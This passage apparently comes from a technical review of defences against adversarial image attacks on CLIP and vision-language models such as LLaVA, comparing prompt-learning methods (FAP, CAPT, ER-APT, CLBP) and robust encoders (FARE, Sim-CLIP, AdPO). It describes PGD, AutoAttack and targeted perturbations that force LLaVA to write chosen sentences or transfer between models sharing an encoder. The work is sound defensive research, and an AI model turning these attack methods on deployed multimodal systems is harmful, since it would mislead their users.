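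APT, the strongest of the text-only methods at the start, needed a robust encoder, and text prompts achieve very little without one. In 2024, Zhou, Xia and colleagues, in *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models*, trained a text prompt on attacked images with CLIP's standard encoder, using 16 images per class and a budget of 1/255. Robust accuracy averaged 6.4% over 11 datasets, compared with 4.3% for hand-written prompts. Their own method, FAP, which puts prompts in both encoders, reached 34.6%. (They are not the Zhou, Yang and colleagues who searched for real words.)

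### How FAP works

In every layer of CLIP's vision transformer, the vector for each image patch takes in information from the others. Trainable vectors placed among the patches also exchange information with them, so they can change how the frozen layers process an image. A border of learned pixels only changes the input to the first layer.

FAP adds two vectors to each of the first nine layers of both the image encoder and the text encoder. Training adjusts the image vectors and a linear projection, which computes the text vectors from the image vectors. This comes to about 420,000 trainable numbers, more than 50 times as many as in a shared text prompt of 16 vectors.

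Zhou and colleagues object that TeCoA's fixed sentences describe the picture but not the perturbation. Nobody could write better ones by hand, because the perturbations are invisible and keep changing during training. In FAP, mistakes on attacked images also adjust the text vectors, moving them towards places that attacked images can match more easily.

One round of training has four steps:

1. Put the current vectors in both encoders and compute the class probabilities for a clean image.
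2. Attack the image with two PGD steps at 1/255. The attack ignores the label and makes the probabilities differ as much as possible from those in step 1.
3. Compute the loss from the clean and attacked images.
4. Adjust the image vectors and the projection to lower it.

The loss is

L = −log P_clean(y) + λ · [1 + cos(f(x), f(x + δ))] · KL(P_clean ‖ P_adv)

P_clean and P_adv are the class probabilities for the clean and the attacked image, and λ is 1.5. The first term trains the model to classify clean images correctly, and the KL term penalizes differences between P_clean and P_adv.

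The factor in square brackets is unusual because FAP uses it to reward the model for moving the embeddings of clean and attacked images apart while their class probabilities stay the same. LAAT and AdvFLYP keep these embeddings close together. Zhou and colleagues argue that without this factor, training could reach a low loss with attacks that barely move the embedding, and the model would learn little from them. This concern is odd, since most other defences are designed to keep embeddings from moving much under attack. It makes sense only if the embeddings barely move because the training attack has become weak, rather than because the model has become strong.

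The factor also lets the model lower its loss without becoming more robust. In the dog example, the model gives "dog" a probability of 98.0% for the clean image and 4.7% for the attacked one. If the two image embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the loss is about 7.9. If the similarity drops to 0.2 and the probabilities stay the same, the loss falls to 5.3.

In practice the factor seems to help a little. Adding it raised robust accuracy from 37.7% to 39.2% on the training classes and from 21.2% to 23.7% on new ones, but FAP's results vary by two or three points between runs. The rest of the loss had a much larger effect on the training classes. With TeCoA's loss, which uses only the attacked images, the same prompts scored 30.1% on those classes and 19.0% on new ones.

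### What FAP achieves with a few images

With 16 images per class, FAP averaged 65.3% accuracy on clean images and 34.6% under attack. However, it needs several images per class to outperform a prompt in the image encoder alone. With one image per class, FAP's accuracy under attack was 7.9%, compared with 14.0% for the image-encoder prompt. With four, FAP scored 19.6% and the image-encoder prompt 13.1%.

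Zhou and colleagues also trained FAP on 16 images from each ImageNet class, about 1% of the dataset, and it reached 25.1% robust accuracy on other datasets. An image-only prompt trained on all of ImageNet reached 25.2%, but training it took 50 days on one GPU, compared with 17 hours for FAP.

The most obvious baseline for FAP is what Zhou and colleagues call AdvVLP, a version with unconnected vectors in both encoders and TeCoA's loss. They trained FAP and AdvVLP on half the classes of each dataset and tested them on both halves. Robust accuracy averaged 38.1% for FAP and 32.4% for AdvVLP on the training classes, and 21.9% and 21.6% on the new classes.

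Nearly all of FAP's lead comes from avoiding failed training runs. On Oxford Pets, AdvVLP's clean accuracy on the training classes averaged 61% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 39 points, so at least one run must have failed. Four other datasets had similar problems. On the remaining six, where AdvVLP trained reliably, both methods averaged 36.2% accuracy under attack on the training classes, and AdvVLP did slightly better on new classes (27.1% to 26.5%).

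Zhou and colleagues traced some of these failures to the loss. A model that cannot yet classify the clean images in a small sample may learn nothing from attacked versions of them, and the loss stops falling soon after training starts. When they trained the model on the clean images first, adversarial training worked again. FAP's clean-image term has the same effect without a separate training stage.

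The direction of the projection caused another kind of failure. MaPLe, the earlier design that FAP modifies, computes the image vectors from the text vectors. With FAP's loss, this sometimes made the KL term drop to zero early in training while the model still performed poorly on clean images. Zhou and colleagues think that training had reached a trivial solution through the text prompt, in which clean and attacked images get the same scores. Identical text embeddings would have this effect, because every image would then get the same probabilities. Computing the text vectors from the image vectors gives the text prompt less freedom and prevented the problem.

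### Overfitting to a few attacked images

A few hundred attacked images can teach a prompt things that are true only of those images. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning*, try to limit this by keeping the model close to a frozen CLIP that has no learned prompts. Their method, CAPT, starts from a robust encoder and puts 16 unconnected vectors in each of the first nine layers of both encoders. The loss is

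L = −log P_clean(y) + λ · [(1 − α) · KL(P_adv ‖ P_clean) + α · KL(P_adv ‖ P_frozen)]

P_frozen is the frozen model's prediction for the clean image, and λ is 100. The weight α decides whether the attacked image should follow the model in training or the frozen one. Yang and colleagues describe it as depending on how reliable each model is, but their formula as printed does the reverse:

α = exp(L_frozen) / (exp(L_frozen) + exp(L_clean))

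L_frozen and L_clean are the frozen and trained models' losses on the clean image. If the frozen model's loss is 2.0 and the trained model's is 0.5, the frozen model gets 82% of the weight even though it is worse.

CAPT's reported gain in robustness is much larger at 4/255 than at 1/255. At 4/255, with 16 images per class, CAPT averaged 69.1% accuracy on clean images and 38.2% under attack. Its accuracy under attack was about 15 points higher than that of the linear layer, the most robust method in the earlier comparison with APT. At 1/255, CAPT's accuracy under attack was 52.7%, less than two points above the linear layer's.

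The frozen model accounts for a small part of CAPT's improvement over APT. On ImageNet at 4/255, CAPT without the frozen model scored 60.5% on clean images and 18.5% under attack, far above APT's 40.8% and 12.3%. Adding the frozen model raised accuracy under attack to 21.7% and hardly changed clean accuracy. Most of the improvement must therefore come from the extra prompts and the clean-image term.

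CAPT's figures are also hard to reconcile with other results. In tests by Chen and colleagues with the same budget and number of images, two methods with prompts in both encoders scored 42% to 43% on clean images and 14% under attack. Those tests used half of ImageNet's classes, which should be easier than using all the classes. Longer prompts may have helped CAPT, but they seem unlikely to explain a gap of about 18 points in clean accuracy.

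### More varied attacks during training

FAP trains on one perturbation per image, found by following the gradient from one starting point. *Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models* argues that such perturbations are too much alike, and that a prompt can overfit to them. Its method, ER-APT, keeps nine perturbations for each image and improves them together:

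1. Move all nine by one PGD step.
2. Keep the three that raise the loss most.
3. Make three more by adding small random changes to these, up to a tenth of the budget.
4. Make another three by taking weighted averages of two of the survivors.
5. Repeat, and train on the best three of the final round.

The averaging step is the least obvious choice. Where two perturbations push a pixel in opposite directions, they partly cancel out, so their average may well be a weaker attack than either. The selection step should discard most of these weak attacks.

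ER-APT also adjusts the balance between clean and attacked images during training. After each pass over the data, it compares both parts of the loss with their values from the previous pass and gives more weight to the one that is falling more slowly. Its loss has the same clean-image and KL terms as FAP's, but leaves out the factor that pushes the embeddings apart.

With 16 images per class, robust accuracy rose from FAP's 34.6% to 36.2%. The gain was larger when training used only half the classes, at 3.8 points on those classes and 4.4 on the new ones. This fits the idea that varied attacks reduce overfitting. Removing the evolved attacks lowered accuracy more than removing the changing weights did. Training took 1.4 to 1.7 times as long as FAP's on the four datasets with published timings.

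AMPT, which mixes several prompts for each image, addresses the same problem but uses prompts only in the text encoder. Zhao and colleagues expect it to combine well with FAP but did not test the combination.

### Prompts that depend on the image

FAP, CAPT and ER-APT use the same image prompt for every picture once training is over. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, want text and image to correct each other separately for each picture. Their method, CLBP, trains two small networks around the frozen encoders:

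1. Compute the text embeddings of "a photo of a [class]", which an image attack cannot change. These serve as the anchor.
2. The first small network turns the text embeddings into vectors for the image encoder, which then computes the image embedding.
3. The second turns that image embedding into a change to the learned text vectors, which gives new text embeddings for this picture.
4. Feed the new text embeddings back into step 2, and compare the result with the classes.

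Unlike the other methods, CLBP also makes 32 randomly altered copies of each picture at test time. It runs all of them through these steps and averages the results, giving more weight to copies whose embeddings agree with the others.

Liu and colleagues report by far the highest figures for prompts on a standard encoder. With 16 images per class at 1/255, CLBP averaged 72.7% on clean images and 65.1% under attack, compared with FAP's 65.3% and 34.6%. They attribute the difference to prompts that adapt to each image.

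In the paper's own ablation, much of the gain came from something other than the two small networks and the anchor. Without any of these, the system still scored 84.5% under attack on Caltech101 and 35.6% on textures, compared with 67.3% and 31.3% for FAP. The most likely reason is the averaging over 32 copies, which also makes it harder for an attacker to compute a useful gradient. On textures, adding only the network that changes the image prompts raised the score to 39.8%, while adding only the one that changes the text raised it to 50.2%. Both networks and the anchor together brought it to 56.7%. Adapting the text to the picture therefore helped more than changing the image prompts, which is some evidence against the view that the image side matters most.

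The loop itself adds less than one point on either dataset. Liu and colleagues prove that repeated updates settle on a single answer if each update shrinks differences, and they found experimentally that one update is enough. On textures, accuracy rose from 38.5% to 54.5% after the first update and stayed there after the second. But the image embedding, a vector of length one, started only about two millionths from its final position. Nearly all the improvement must have come from the new text embeddings, so the text hardly corrects the image a second time.

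### Results on training classes and new classes

Several of these methods have been through the same kind of test, which trains them on half of each dataset's classes. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under 100-step PGD attacks, both averaged over 11 datasets. ADAPT-M is a version of Chen and colleagues' ADAPT with prompts in both encoders. Like FAP, it computes the text vectors from the image vectors, and its decoys also have their own prompts in both encoders.

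| Method | Prompts in | Encoder | Training ε | Images per class | Training classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only prompt | image | standard | 1/255 | 16 | 31.7 / 14.4 | 30.4 / 13.4 |
| FAP | both | standard | 1/255 | 16 | 70.5 / 38.1 | 49.6 / 21.9 |
| ER-APT | both | standard | 1/255 | 16 | 71.8 / 41.8 | 53.9 / 26.3 |
| CLBP (32 copies) | both | standard | 1/255 | 16 | 78.8 / 72.4 | 62.5 / 54.9 |
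| Hand-written prompts | none | robust | 4/255 | 0 | 44.5 / 14.6 | 42.2 / 16.1 |
| APT | text | robust | 4/255 | 16 | 58.6 / 27.4 | 30.1 / 11.0 |
| ADAPT | text | robust | 4/255 | 16 | 60.0 / 27.5 | 39.0 / 15.7 |
| FAP | both | robust | 4/255 | 16 | 58.0 / 28.0 | 39.8 / 16.2 |
| ADAPT-M | both | robust | 4/255 | 16 | 56.8 / 28.5 | 41.4 / 17.8 |

The tests used the same attack budget as training, so the attacks in the lower half were four times as large as those in the upper half, and figures from the two halves are not comparable. FAP appears in both halves, and its results show how much the setting matters.

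In the lower half, only ADAPT-M clearly beats hand-written prompts on attacked images of new classes, and its lead is less than two points. FAP, which was trained on 16 images for each of the other classes, does about as well as hand-written prompts.

### What each prompt contributes

On a standard encoder, text and image prompts each seem to work poorly without the other. In Zhou and colleagues' tests with 16 images per class and TeCoA's loss, robust accuracy was 6.4% with a text prompt, 14.3% with an image prompt and 30.8% with unconnected prompts in both encoders. On flowers, the figures were 9.0%, 22.0% and 58.7%.

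This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prompting both encoders, because the single prompts entered only at the input, while the joint ones entered at nine layers. Depth matters a lot. In a separate test of FAP, robust accuracy was 19.0% with prompts in two layers and 58.0% with prompts in ten. (Zhou and colleagues label the dataset as cars, but the figures fit their results for flowers much better.) The image-only prompt also failed to train on some datasets. Its clean accuracy on food was 1.1%, about chance for 101 classes. A fair test would put vectors in nine layers of the image encoder and leave the text unchanged, but Zhou and colleagues didn't include one in their comparison.

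Having prompts in both encoders matters more than connecting them. When Zhou and colleagues trained AdvVLP's unconnected prompts with FAP's loss, robust accuracy was 39.0% on the training classes and 22.5% on new ones, slightly higher than FAP's.

On a robust encoder, the image prompt adds much less. The best comparison is between ADAPT and ADAPT-M, since both use decoys and stay close to the hand-written prompts. Adding image prompts raised robust accuracy by 1.0 point on the training classes and 2.1 points on new ones. Clean accuracy fell by 3.2 points on the training classes and rose by 2.4 on new ones. The effect depends on the dataset. For new texture classes, robust accuracy rose from 15.2% to 20.1%, but for new classes of satellite images it fell from 26.6% to 20.1%.

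The argument for prompts in both encoders is therefore strongest when the image encoder has not already been made robust. A standard image encoder needs something to change how it processes attacked images, and a text prompt cannot do that. Adversarial fine-tuning already makes most of this change by updating the encoder's weights.

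## The view that the image encoder is best made robust without text

Defences that use class names, captions or learned prompts protect the match between images and some chosen text. But developers also use CLIP's image encoder with text that nobody chose in advance, or with no text at all. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo pass its output to a language model, and an image search can compare two photographs directly. On this view, a defence trained on ImageNet's class names, or on any other set of words, protects these uses only by luck, so it is better to train the encoder to give an attacked image nearly the same embedding that the original CLIP gave the clean one. Anything built on the original embeddings should then keep working.

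When models share an image encoder, an attack on one can also work on the others. Schlarmann and colleagues computed perturbations at 4/255 against OpenFlamingo and gave the attacked images to LLaVA, which has a different language model but the same image encoder. LLaVA's score for agreement with human-written captions fell from 115.5 on clean images to 25.5 on the attacked ones. When they replaced the encoder with one trained by their own method, FARE, the attacked images no longer did any noticeable harm.

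### How FARE works

FARE stands for "fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings". Its loss is

L = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖²

where f is the encoder in training and f₀ is a frozen copy of the original. PGD takes ten steps to push the attacked embedding as far as it can from f₀(x), and training then brings it back.

FARE uses no labels or captions, so it doesn't need the text encoder and can be trained on any collection of images. Schlarmann and colleagues used ImageNet's images to keep the comparison with TeCoA fair.

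The same loss also limits how far the embeddings of clean images move. The allowed perturbations include zero, so a clean image's embedding can never be further from f₀(x) than that of the worst attacked version of that image. If training brought the loss to zero, the new encoder would match the old one exactly on clean training images.

TeCoA has no such term, and Schlarmann and colleagues also criticize its loss for using cosine similarity, which ignores the length of an embedding. Training could double one image embedding's length and halve another's without changing the loss. This would not matter for zero-shot classification, which also ignores length, but LLaVA's language model receives vectors that have not been scaled to length one.

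The figures are average squared distances between each encoder's embeddings and the original embeddings on 500 ImageNet images. Both robust encoders were trained at 4/255.

| Encoder | Clean images | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA | 292.7 | 335.0 |
| FARE | 47.6 | 81.9 |

With TeCoA, the attack adds little to the distance, but training has already moved the clean images a long way.

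### Why a small change in the embedding limits the change for any text

Schlarmann and colleagues prove that if the image embedding stays close to the original, its similarity to every possible text does too:

|cos(f(x), g(t)) − cos(f₀(x), g(t))| ≤ (2 / ‖f₀(x)‖) · ‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖

The proof is short:

1. Scale all the embeddings to length one. Each cosine similarity is now the product of the text vector and an image vector, so the difference between the two similarities is the product of the text vector and the difference between the two image vectors.
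2. Multiplying a vector by one of length one cannot give more than the vector's own length. The difference in similarity is therefore at most the distance between the two scaled image vectors, whatever the text.
3. By the triangle inequality, that distance is at most twice the distance between the unscaled vectors, divided by the length of either one.

The text disappears in step 2, so the limit applies equally to "dog", a full caption and a class that nobody has thought of yet. The proof does not require a clean image, so f(x + δ) can replace f(x).

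Suppose the original embedding of the dog photograph has length 10 and an attack moves it by less than 0.1. Each similarity then changes by less than 0.02. The photograph's original similarity was 0.28 to "dog" and 0.24 to "cat", so "cat" cannot overtake "dog".

Real embeddings move much further than this. FARE's average squared distance of 81.9 under attack corresponds to a distance of about 9. At that distance, the theorem limits the change in similarity to 0.02 only if the embeddings have a length of about 900, and CLIP's are far shorter. The theorem explains why lowering FARE's loss should help with all text at once, but it guarantees very little at the losses training reaches.

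It also covers only the encoder's final embedding, while LLaVA uses the vectors for individual image patches from the second-to-last layer. FARE's robustness still carries over to LLaVA. Schlarmann and colleagues tried including the patch vectors in the loss, but this took more memory and computation and brought no improvement.

### FARE and TeCoA on unseen datasets

The main comparison used the large version of CLIP found in LLaVA and OpenFlamingo. Both methods trained the model for two passes over ImageNet. The tests used two improved PGD attacks in the style of AutoAttack, each of which ran for 100 steps and used the class names of the dataset being tested.

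| Encoder, training budget | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | 13 other datasets, clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

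On clean images from the unseen datasets, FARE leads TeCoA by about seven points at both training budgets. Under attack, the two are much closer. FARE's half-point lead in the last column comes entirely from PCAM, a two-class tissue dataset on which it seems to give every image the same answer. Without PCAM, both methods average about 31% in that column, while FARE's lead at 2/255 barely changes.

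The clean results also limit the claim that FARE protects every later use. On photographs of cars, the original CLIP scores 77.9%, FARE trained at 4/255 scores 63.8% and TeCoA scores 37.9%. But on satellite images, accuracy falls from 62.6% to 18.3% with FARE, which is lower than TeCoA's 22.5%. Because FARE trains without text, it doesn't depend on a list of words, but it still depends on ImageNet's pictures and keeps embeddings close to the original CLIP's only for images like those.

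### A replacement encoder for LLaVA and OpenFlamingo

Because FARE's embeddings stay close to the originals, a developer can swap its encoder into a finished system without retraining anything else. Schlarmann and colleagues did this with LLaVA and OpenFlamingo. They then attacked each whole system, using human-written captions and correct answers to guide the perturbations. The table shows some of the LLaVA results, with caption scores on COCO and accuracy on VQAv2 questions.

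| Encoder, training budget | Captions: clean | 4/255 | Questions: clean | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 23.0% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |

With OpenFlamingo, FARE's lead over TeCoA was again larger on clean images. Averaged over four captioning and question-answering datasets, FARE scored 47.5 to TeCoA's 41.9 on clean images and 14.3 to 13.7 under attack at 4/255, with both encoders trained at 4/255. When asked whether particular objects were in a picture, LLaVA also made fewer mistakes with FARE than with TeCoA, though more than with the original encoder.

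Attacks at 4/255 that tried to make LLaVA write a particular sentence succeeded in all 150 attempts with the original encoder, but never with either encoder trained at 4/255. These attacks ran for 10,000 steps. Shorter attacks could make a weak defence look strong, since at 2/255 a 500-step attack succeeded on just 59% of attempts even against the undefended model.

It is less clear that FARE does better because it avoids text. *AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) compared several encoders in LLaVA, all trained at 2/255. Two of them, PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR, use class names but also have terms that keep the model close to the original CLIP. Averaged over four datasets, both scored about 69 on clean images, compared with 71 for FARE and 62 for TeCoA. Under attack at 2/255, PMG-AFT, TGA-ZSR and FARE all scored about 33, and TeCoA scored 28. Most of FARE's advantage over TeCoA therefore seems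 to come from staying close to the original model, which a method can do with or without text.

### Whether attacks that use text get past FARE

An attacker who knows the class names can change an answer by moving an image's embedding a short distance, such as from "dog" towards "cat". FARE never trains on attacks aimed in that direction. Its training attack moves the embedding as far as possible in any direction, so much of the training may go towards resisting changes that would never alter an answer. TeCoA's training concentrates on the directions that separate class names.

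The results support this objection in two situations. The first is on ImageNet, where TeCoA was trained on the same class names that the attacker uses. TeCoA leads FARE there by 11 points at 4/255, even when both were trained at that budget. The second is when the attack is larger than the training budget. Schlarmann and colleagues trained both methods at 1/255 on a smaller CLIP model. On unseen datasets, both scored about 38% against attacks of that size, but at 4/255 TeCoA scored 9.6% and FARE 2.9%.

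Outside these situations, FARE holds up well against attacks that use text. All the classification attacks used class names, and FARE trained at 4/255 was at least as robust as TeCoA on unseen datasets. The attacks on LLaVA used full captions, and FARE did better than TeCoA on captioning. This fits the theorem, since an attack guided by text can't move an embedding further than the strongest text-free attack can. But text can still help, as QT-AFT's gains over FARE on a smaller CLIP model show.

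### Sim-CLIP and the choice of distance

Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, kept FARE's general approach but changed how training measures the distance between embeddings. They argue that squared distance works poorly in spaces with many dimensions, where all points tend to be about equally far apart, and that it gives too much weight to small differences between pixels. Sim-CLIP uses cosine similarity instead:

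L = −½ · [cos(R_adv, stop(R_clean)) + cos(R_clean, stop(R_adv))]

R_clean and R_adv are the embeddings of the clean and the attacked image, both computed by the encoder being trained. "Stop" means that training treats the value as a constant, so no gradient flows through it.

The argument for cosine similarity is weak. For vectors of length one, squared distance equals 2 − 2 · cos, so Sim-CLIP still minimizes the squared distance between embeddings, after rescaling them to length one. FARE also compares embeddings, not pixels. Cosine similarity leaves the length of the embeddings free to drift, which brings back the problem that Schlarmann and colleagues found in TeCoA.

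A bigger change is that the original encoder no longer appears in the loss. Sim-CLIP brings the clean and attacked embeddings together, but nothing holds either of them near its old position. An encoder that gave every image the same embedding would have a perfect loss. Hossain and Imteaj added the stop operation to prevent this collapse, but in the formula as printed it can't do so. One half of the loss adjusts the weights through R_adv and the other through R_clean, and together they give exactly half the gradient of the plain cosine loss. The more likely reason that Sim-CLIP doesn't collapse is that it starts from a working CLIP and trains for only two passes at a low learning rate. (Hossain and Imteaj also describe the training as free of labels, although their formula for the attack includes the true label.)

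Hossain and Imteaj report that Sim-CLIP beats FARE on nearly every test. With both encoders trained at 4/255 and LLaVA attacked at 4/255, the COCO caption score was 90.3 with Sim-CLIP and 83.5 with FARE. But Schlarmann and colleagues had measured only 40.9 for FARE in the same setting, so Hossain and Imteaj's attack was probably much weaker.

### A stronger test of encoders in LLaVA

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, compared eight image encoders in LLaVA. They retrained FARE and Sim-CLIP at 4/255 on larger images, to match the resolution of LLaVA's usual encoder. The other robust encoders differed in their training data:

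- ViT-B/16 (AT) trained only on attacked ImageNet images and their labels.
- AdvXLCLIP-L and AdvXLCLIP-H trained on attacked web images and their captions from the start, as ΔCLIP did in *Double Visual Defense*.
- AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G had similar training on web images and captions, followed by adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet.

Each test used 500 images per dataset and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The basic attack was an improved PGD with 100 steps, guided by one correct caption or answer. The stronger version tried several correct captions or answers, dropped the images on which LLaVA already failed, and attacked the rest again with more precise arithmetic. The table gives average scores on two captioning datasets and average accuracy on four question datasets.

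| Encoder | Captions: clean | Basic attack | Stronger attack | Questions: clean | Basic attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B/16 (AT) | 54.3 | 20.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 19.1% | 10.1% |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 30.3 | 11.2 | 46.4% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 56.2 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 27.6% | 22.4% |
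| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 32.5% | 25.9% |

Sim-CLIP was reported to outperform FARE, but here it does worse on average in every column. It does better than FARE on two of the question datasets under the stronger attack.

The larger problem for the text-free view is the gap between FARE and AdvXLCLIP-L. The two encoders are the same size, but AdvXLCLIP-L, which was trained with captions, is better on clean images and scores more than three times as high on captioning under the stronger attack. Malik and colleagues attribute this gap to FARE's requirement that the new embeddings stay close to CLIP's, which they think limits robustness. They conclude that training on images and text together is essential and that more image data alone would not be enough.

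Their experiments don't establish this, because apart from FARE and Sim-CLIP, the only encoder adversarially trained without captions is ViT-B/16 (AT), which is small and trained only on ImageNet. The comparison includes no encoder trained without text on a web-sized collection of attacked images, so the advantage of AdvXLCLIP-L could come from the captions, the amount of data or both. The paper also describes FARE and Sim-CLIP as plug-in encoders in some places and as part of full LLaVA training in others. If only the other encoders had a language model trained to work with them, the comparison favours those encoders.

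One result supports the complaint about class names. AdvXL-H and AdvXLCLIP-H come from the same family, but only AdvXL-H was further fine-tuned on ImageNet. Under the stronger attack, its average caption score was 32.9, compared with 44.2 for AdvXLCLIP-H.

Malik and colleagues then trained LLaVA itself on attacked images during instruction tuning, much as *Double Visual Defense* did, with three PGD steps at a budget of 4/255. They normally kept the image encoder frozen and adjusted only the language model and the layer connecting the two.

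With AdvXLCLIP-L, this raised the caption score under the stronger attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and question accuracy from 25.9% to 30.2%. Clean scores fell by 4.0 and 2.5 points. When they also trained the image encoder, the caption score under the stronger attack was 35.1, although clean performance was slightly better. They think the extra training damages the robustness the encoder already has.

The same training failed with the original CLIP encoder, as Wang, Xie and colleagues had also found. The clean caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and performance under the stronger attack stayed at or near zero. Apparently the language model, like a text prompt, can't make up for a standard encoder's weakness.

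### Text as the training signal in AdPO

AdPO also retrains only the image encoder and creates attacked images as FARE does, without text. But its loss depends on what a language model writes about the images. It adapts preference optimization, a way of training language models to make a preferred answer more likely than a rejected one.

1. Attack an image by pushing its embedding away from the original.
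2. Ask a small vision-language model to describe both versions. Its description of the clean image, y_good, is the preferred answer, and its description of the attacked image, y_bad, is the rejected one.
3. Adjust the image encoder to make y_good more likely for the clean image and y_bad less likely for the attacked one.

The loss for step 3 is

L_pref = −log σ( β · log [π(y_good | x) / π₀(y_good | x)] − β · log [π(y_bad | x + δ) / π₀(y_bad | x + δ)] )

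Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a description, and π₀ is the probability a frozen copy gives it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. At the start, the two models give the same probabilities, so the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the good description and halves that of the bad one, the loss falls to 0.626.

This loss gives the model no reason to describe the attacked image correctly, since replacing one wrong description with another would also lower it. AdPO therefore adds a second term:

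L_adv = −Σₜ wₜ · log π(word t of y_good | x + δ)

The method trains the model to produce the clean image's description when given the attacked image. The weight wₜ on each word of the description is the probability that the model currently gives that word, so the words with the highest probability count the most.

Liu and colleagues trained the AdPO encoder at 2/255 with a language model of 450 million weights, then moved it into the 7-billion-weight version of LLaVA. On clean images, the COCO caption score was 115.3, almost the same as with the original encoder. Under attacks of 4/255, it was 47.6, compared with 31.0 for FARE trained at 2/255 and 40.9 for FARE trained at 4/255. Under attacks of 2/255, VQAv2 accuracy was 52.3% with AdPO and 34.9% with FARE.

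The weights wₜ account for much of this gain. With equal weights for all words, accuracy under attack on VQAv2 fell to 41.1%, and clean accuracy fell from 73.6% to 70.0%.

AdPO is close to FARE in that it needs no labels, human-written captions or CLIP text encoder, and it also worked on Qwen2.5-VL, whose image encoder doesn't come from CLIP. But AdPO also uses the model's own descriptions, which provide information about which changes to an embedding would alter what a language model writes. FARE lacks this information and treats every change alike. For systems that describe images, using the information appears to work better.

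AdPO is weakest when the attacker's sentence is close to the truth. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, an attack changed the description from people "walking" down a busy street to people "playing" on it. When Malik and colleagues tested AdPO with their stronger attack, it did better than FARE but remained similarly limited.

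## Whether prompt-based gains survive an attacker who knows the prompt

Two findings about learned text prompts conflict. Zhang and colleagues added AdvPT's prompts to CLIP's standard encoder and measured gains of 13 to 39 points under PGD. Li and colleagues tried APT on a standard encoder and found that it either did no better under attack than hand-written prompts or collapsed during training. They concluded that a prompt needs a robust encoder.

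APT trains against fresh attacks on its current prompt, while AdvPT trains on attacks computed once, so APT should do better. The most likely explanation for the conflict is that the two groups tested against different attackers.

### What each attacker knows

Both groups assume that the attacker has the weights of both encoders and can change only the image. In Li and colleagues' tests, the attacker also has the learned prompt and computes every perturbation against it. Zhang and colleagues' attacker has no "knowledge of prompt tuning". Their PGD attack doesn't use text. Their AutoAttack test does, but an attacker who doesn't know about the learned prompt would have to use hand-written sentences. The attacked images would then be tested on a model whose text embeddings differ from the ones used in the attack.

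AutoAttack did far more damage than PGD, leaving AdvPT with scores between 4.4% and 28.9% on ViT-B/16, about the same range as on the largest CLIP model. These figures measure how often a perturbation designed for one prompt fails against another, so they don't show how AdvPT would do against perturbations designed for its own prompt.

### What a secret prompt is worth

Li and colleagues measured how much weaker an attack is when the attacker uses a different prompt from the model's. With the six untrained prompts from their first experiment, the mismatch weakened the attack by at most 3.3 points.

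Learned prompts made a much bigger difference. The table shows robust accuracy at 4/255, averaged over 11 datasets, for APT prompts trained on all the data with a TeCoA encoder.

| Prompt used by the attacker | Shared APT prompt | Class-specific APT prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The learned prompt itself | 24.8% | 27.0% |
| "this is a photo of a [class]" | 35.3% | 42.0% |
| "a photo of a [class]" | 35.3% | 42.1% |
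| Class name alone | 35.8% | 42.4% |
| Random digits and class name | 36.6% | 43.4% |
| Random letters and class name | 37.9% | 44.2% |

Hand-written prompts scored 10.3% on the same encoder. The shared learned prompt seems to add 25 points to that score when the attacker uses "a photo of a", but it adds only 14.5 when the attacker uses the learned prompt. More than 40% of the apparent gain therefore depends on the attacker not knowing the prompt, as does nearly half of the gain for class-specific prompts.

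AdvPT's published gains probably include a bonus of this kind. The size of that bonus on a standard encoder is unknown, and it could account for all of the gains.

Li and colleagues also used these results to check whether the learned prompt worked only by making its own gradients useless to an attacker. If so, perturbations computed with other prompts should have done more damage than the direct attack. They did less, so this test gives no sign that APT hides its gradients.

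### APT under stronger attacks

The same APT prompts also kept most of their advantage when Li and colleagues used two stronger attacks, Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack. The Carlini–Wagner attack works directly on the gap between the right class's score and the highest score of any wrong class. For AutoAttack, they cut the ImageNet test set to 5,000 images to save computation.

| Prompt | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
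|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 33.0% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| APT, shared | 54.9% | 24.8% | 22.2% | 19.7% |
| APT, class-specific | 59.4% | 27.0% | 24.7% | 22.5% |

Under AutoAttack, the learned prompts keep roughly four-fifths of their lead over hand-written prompts. The shared prompt's lead shrinks from about 14 points to 11, and the class-specific prompts' lead from about 17 to 14.

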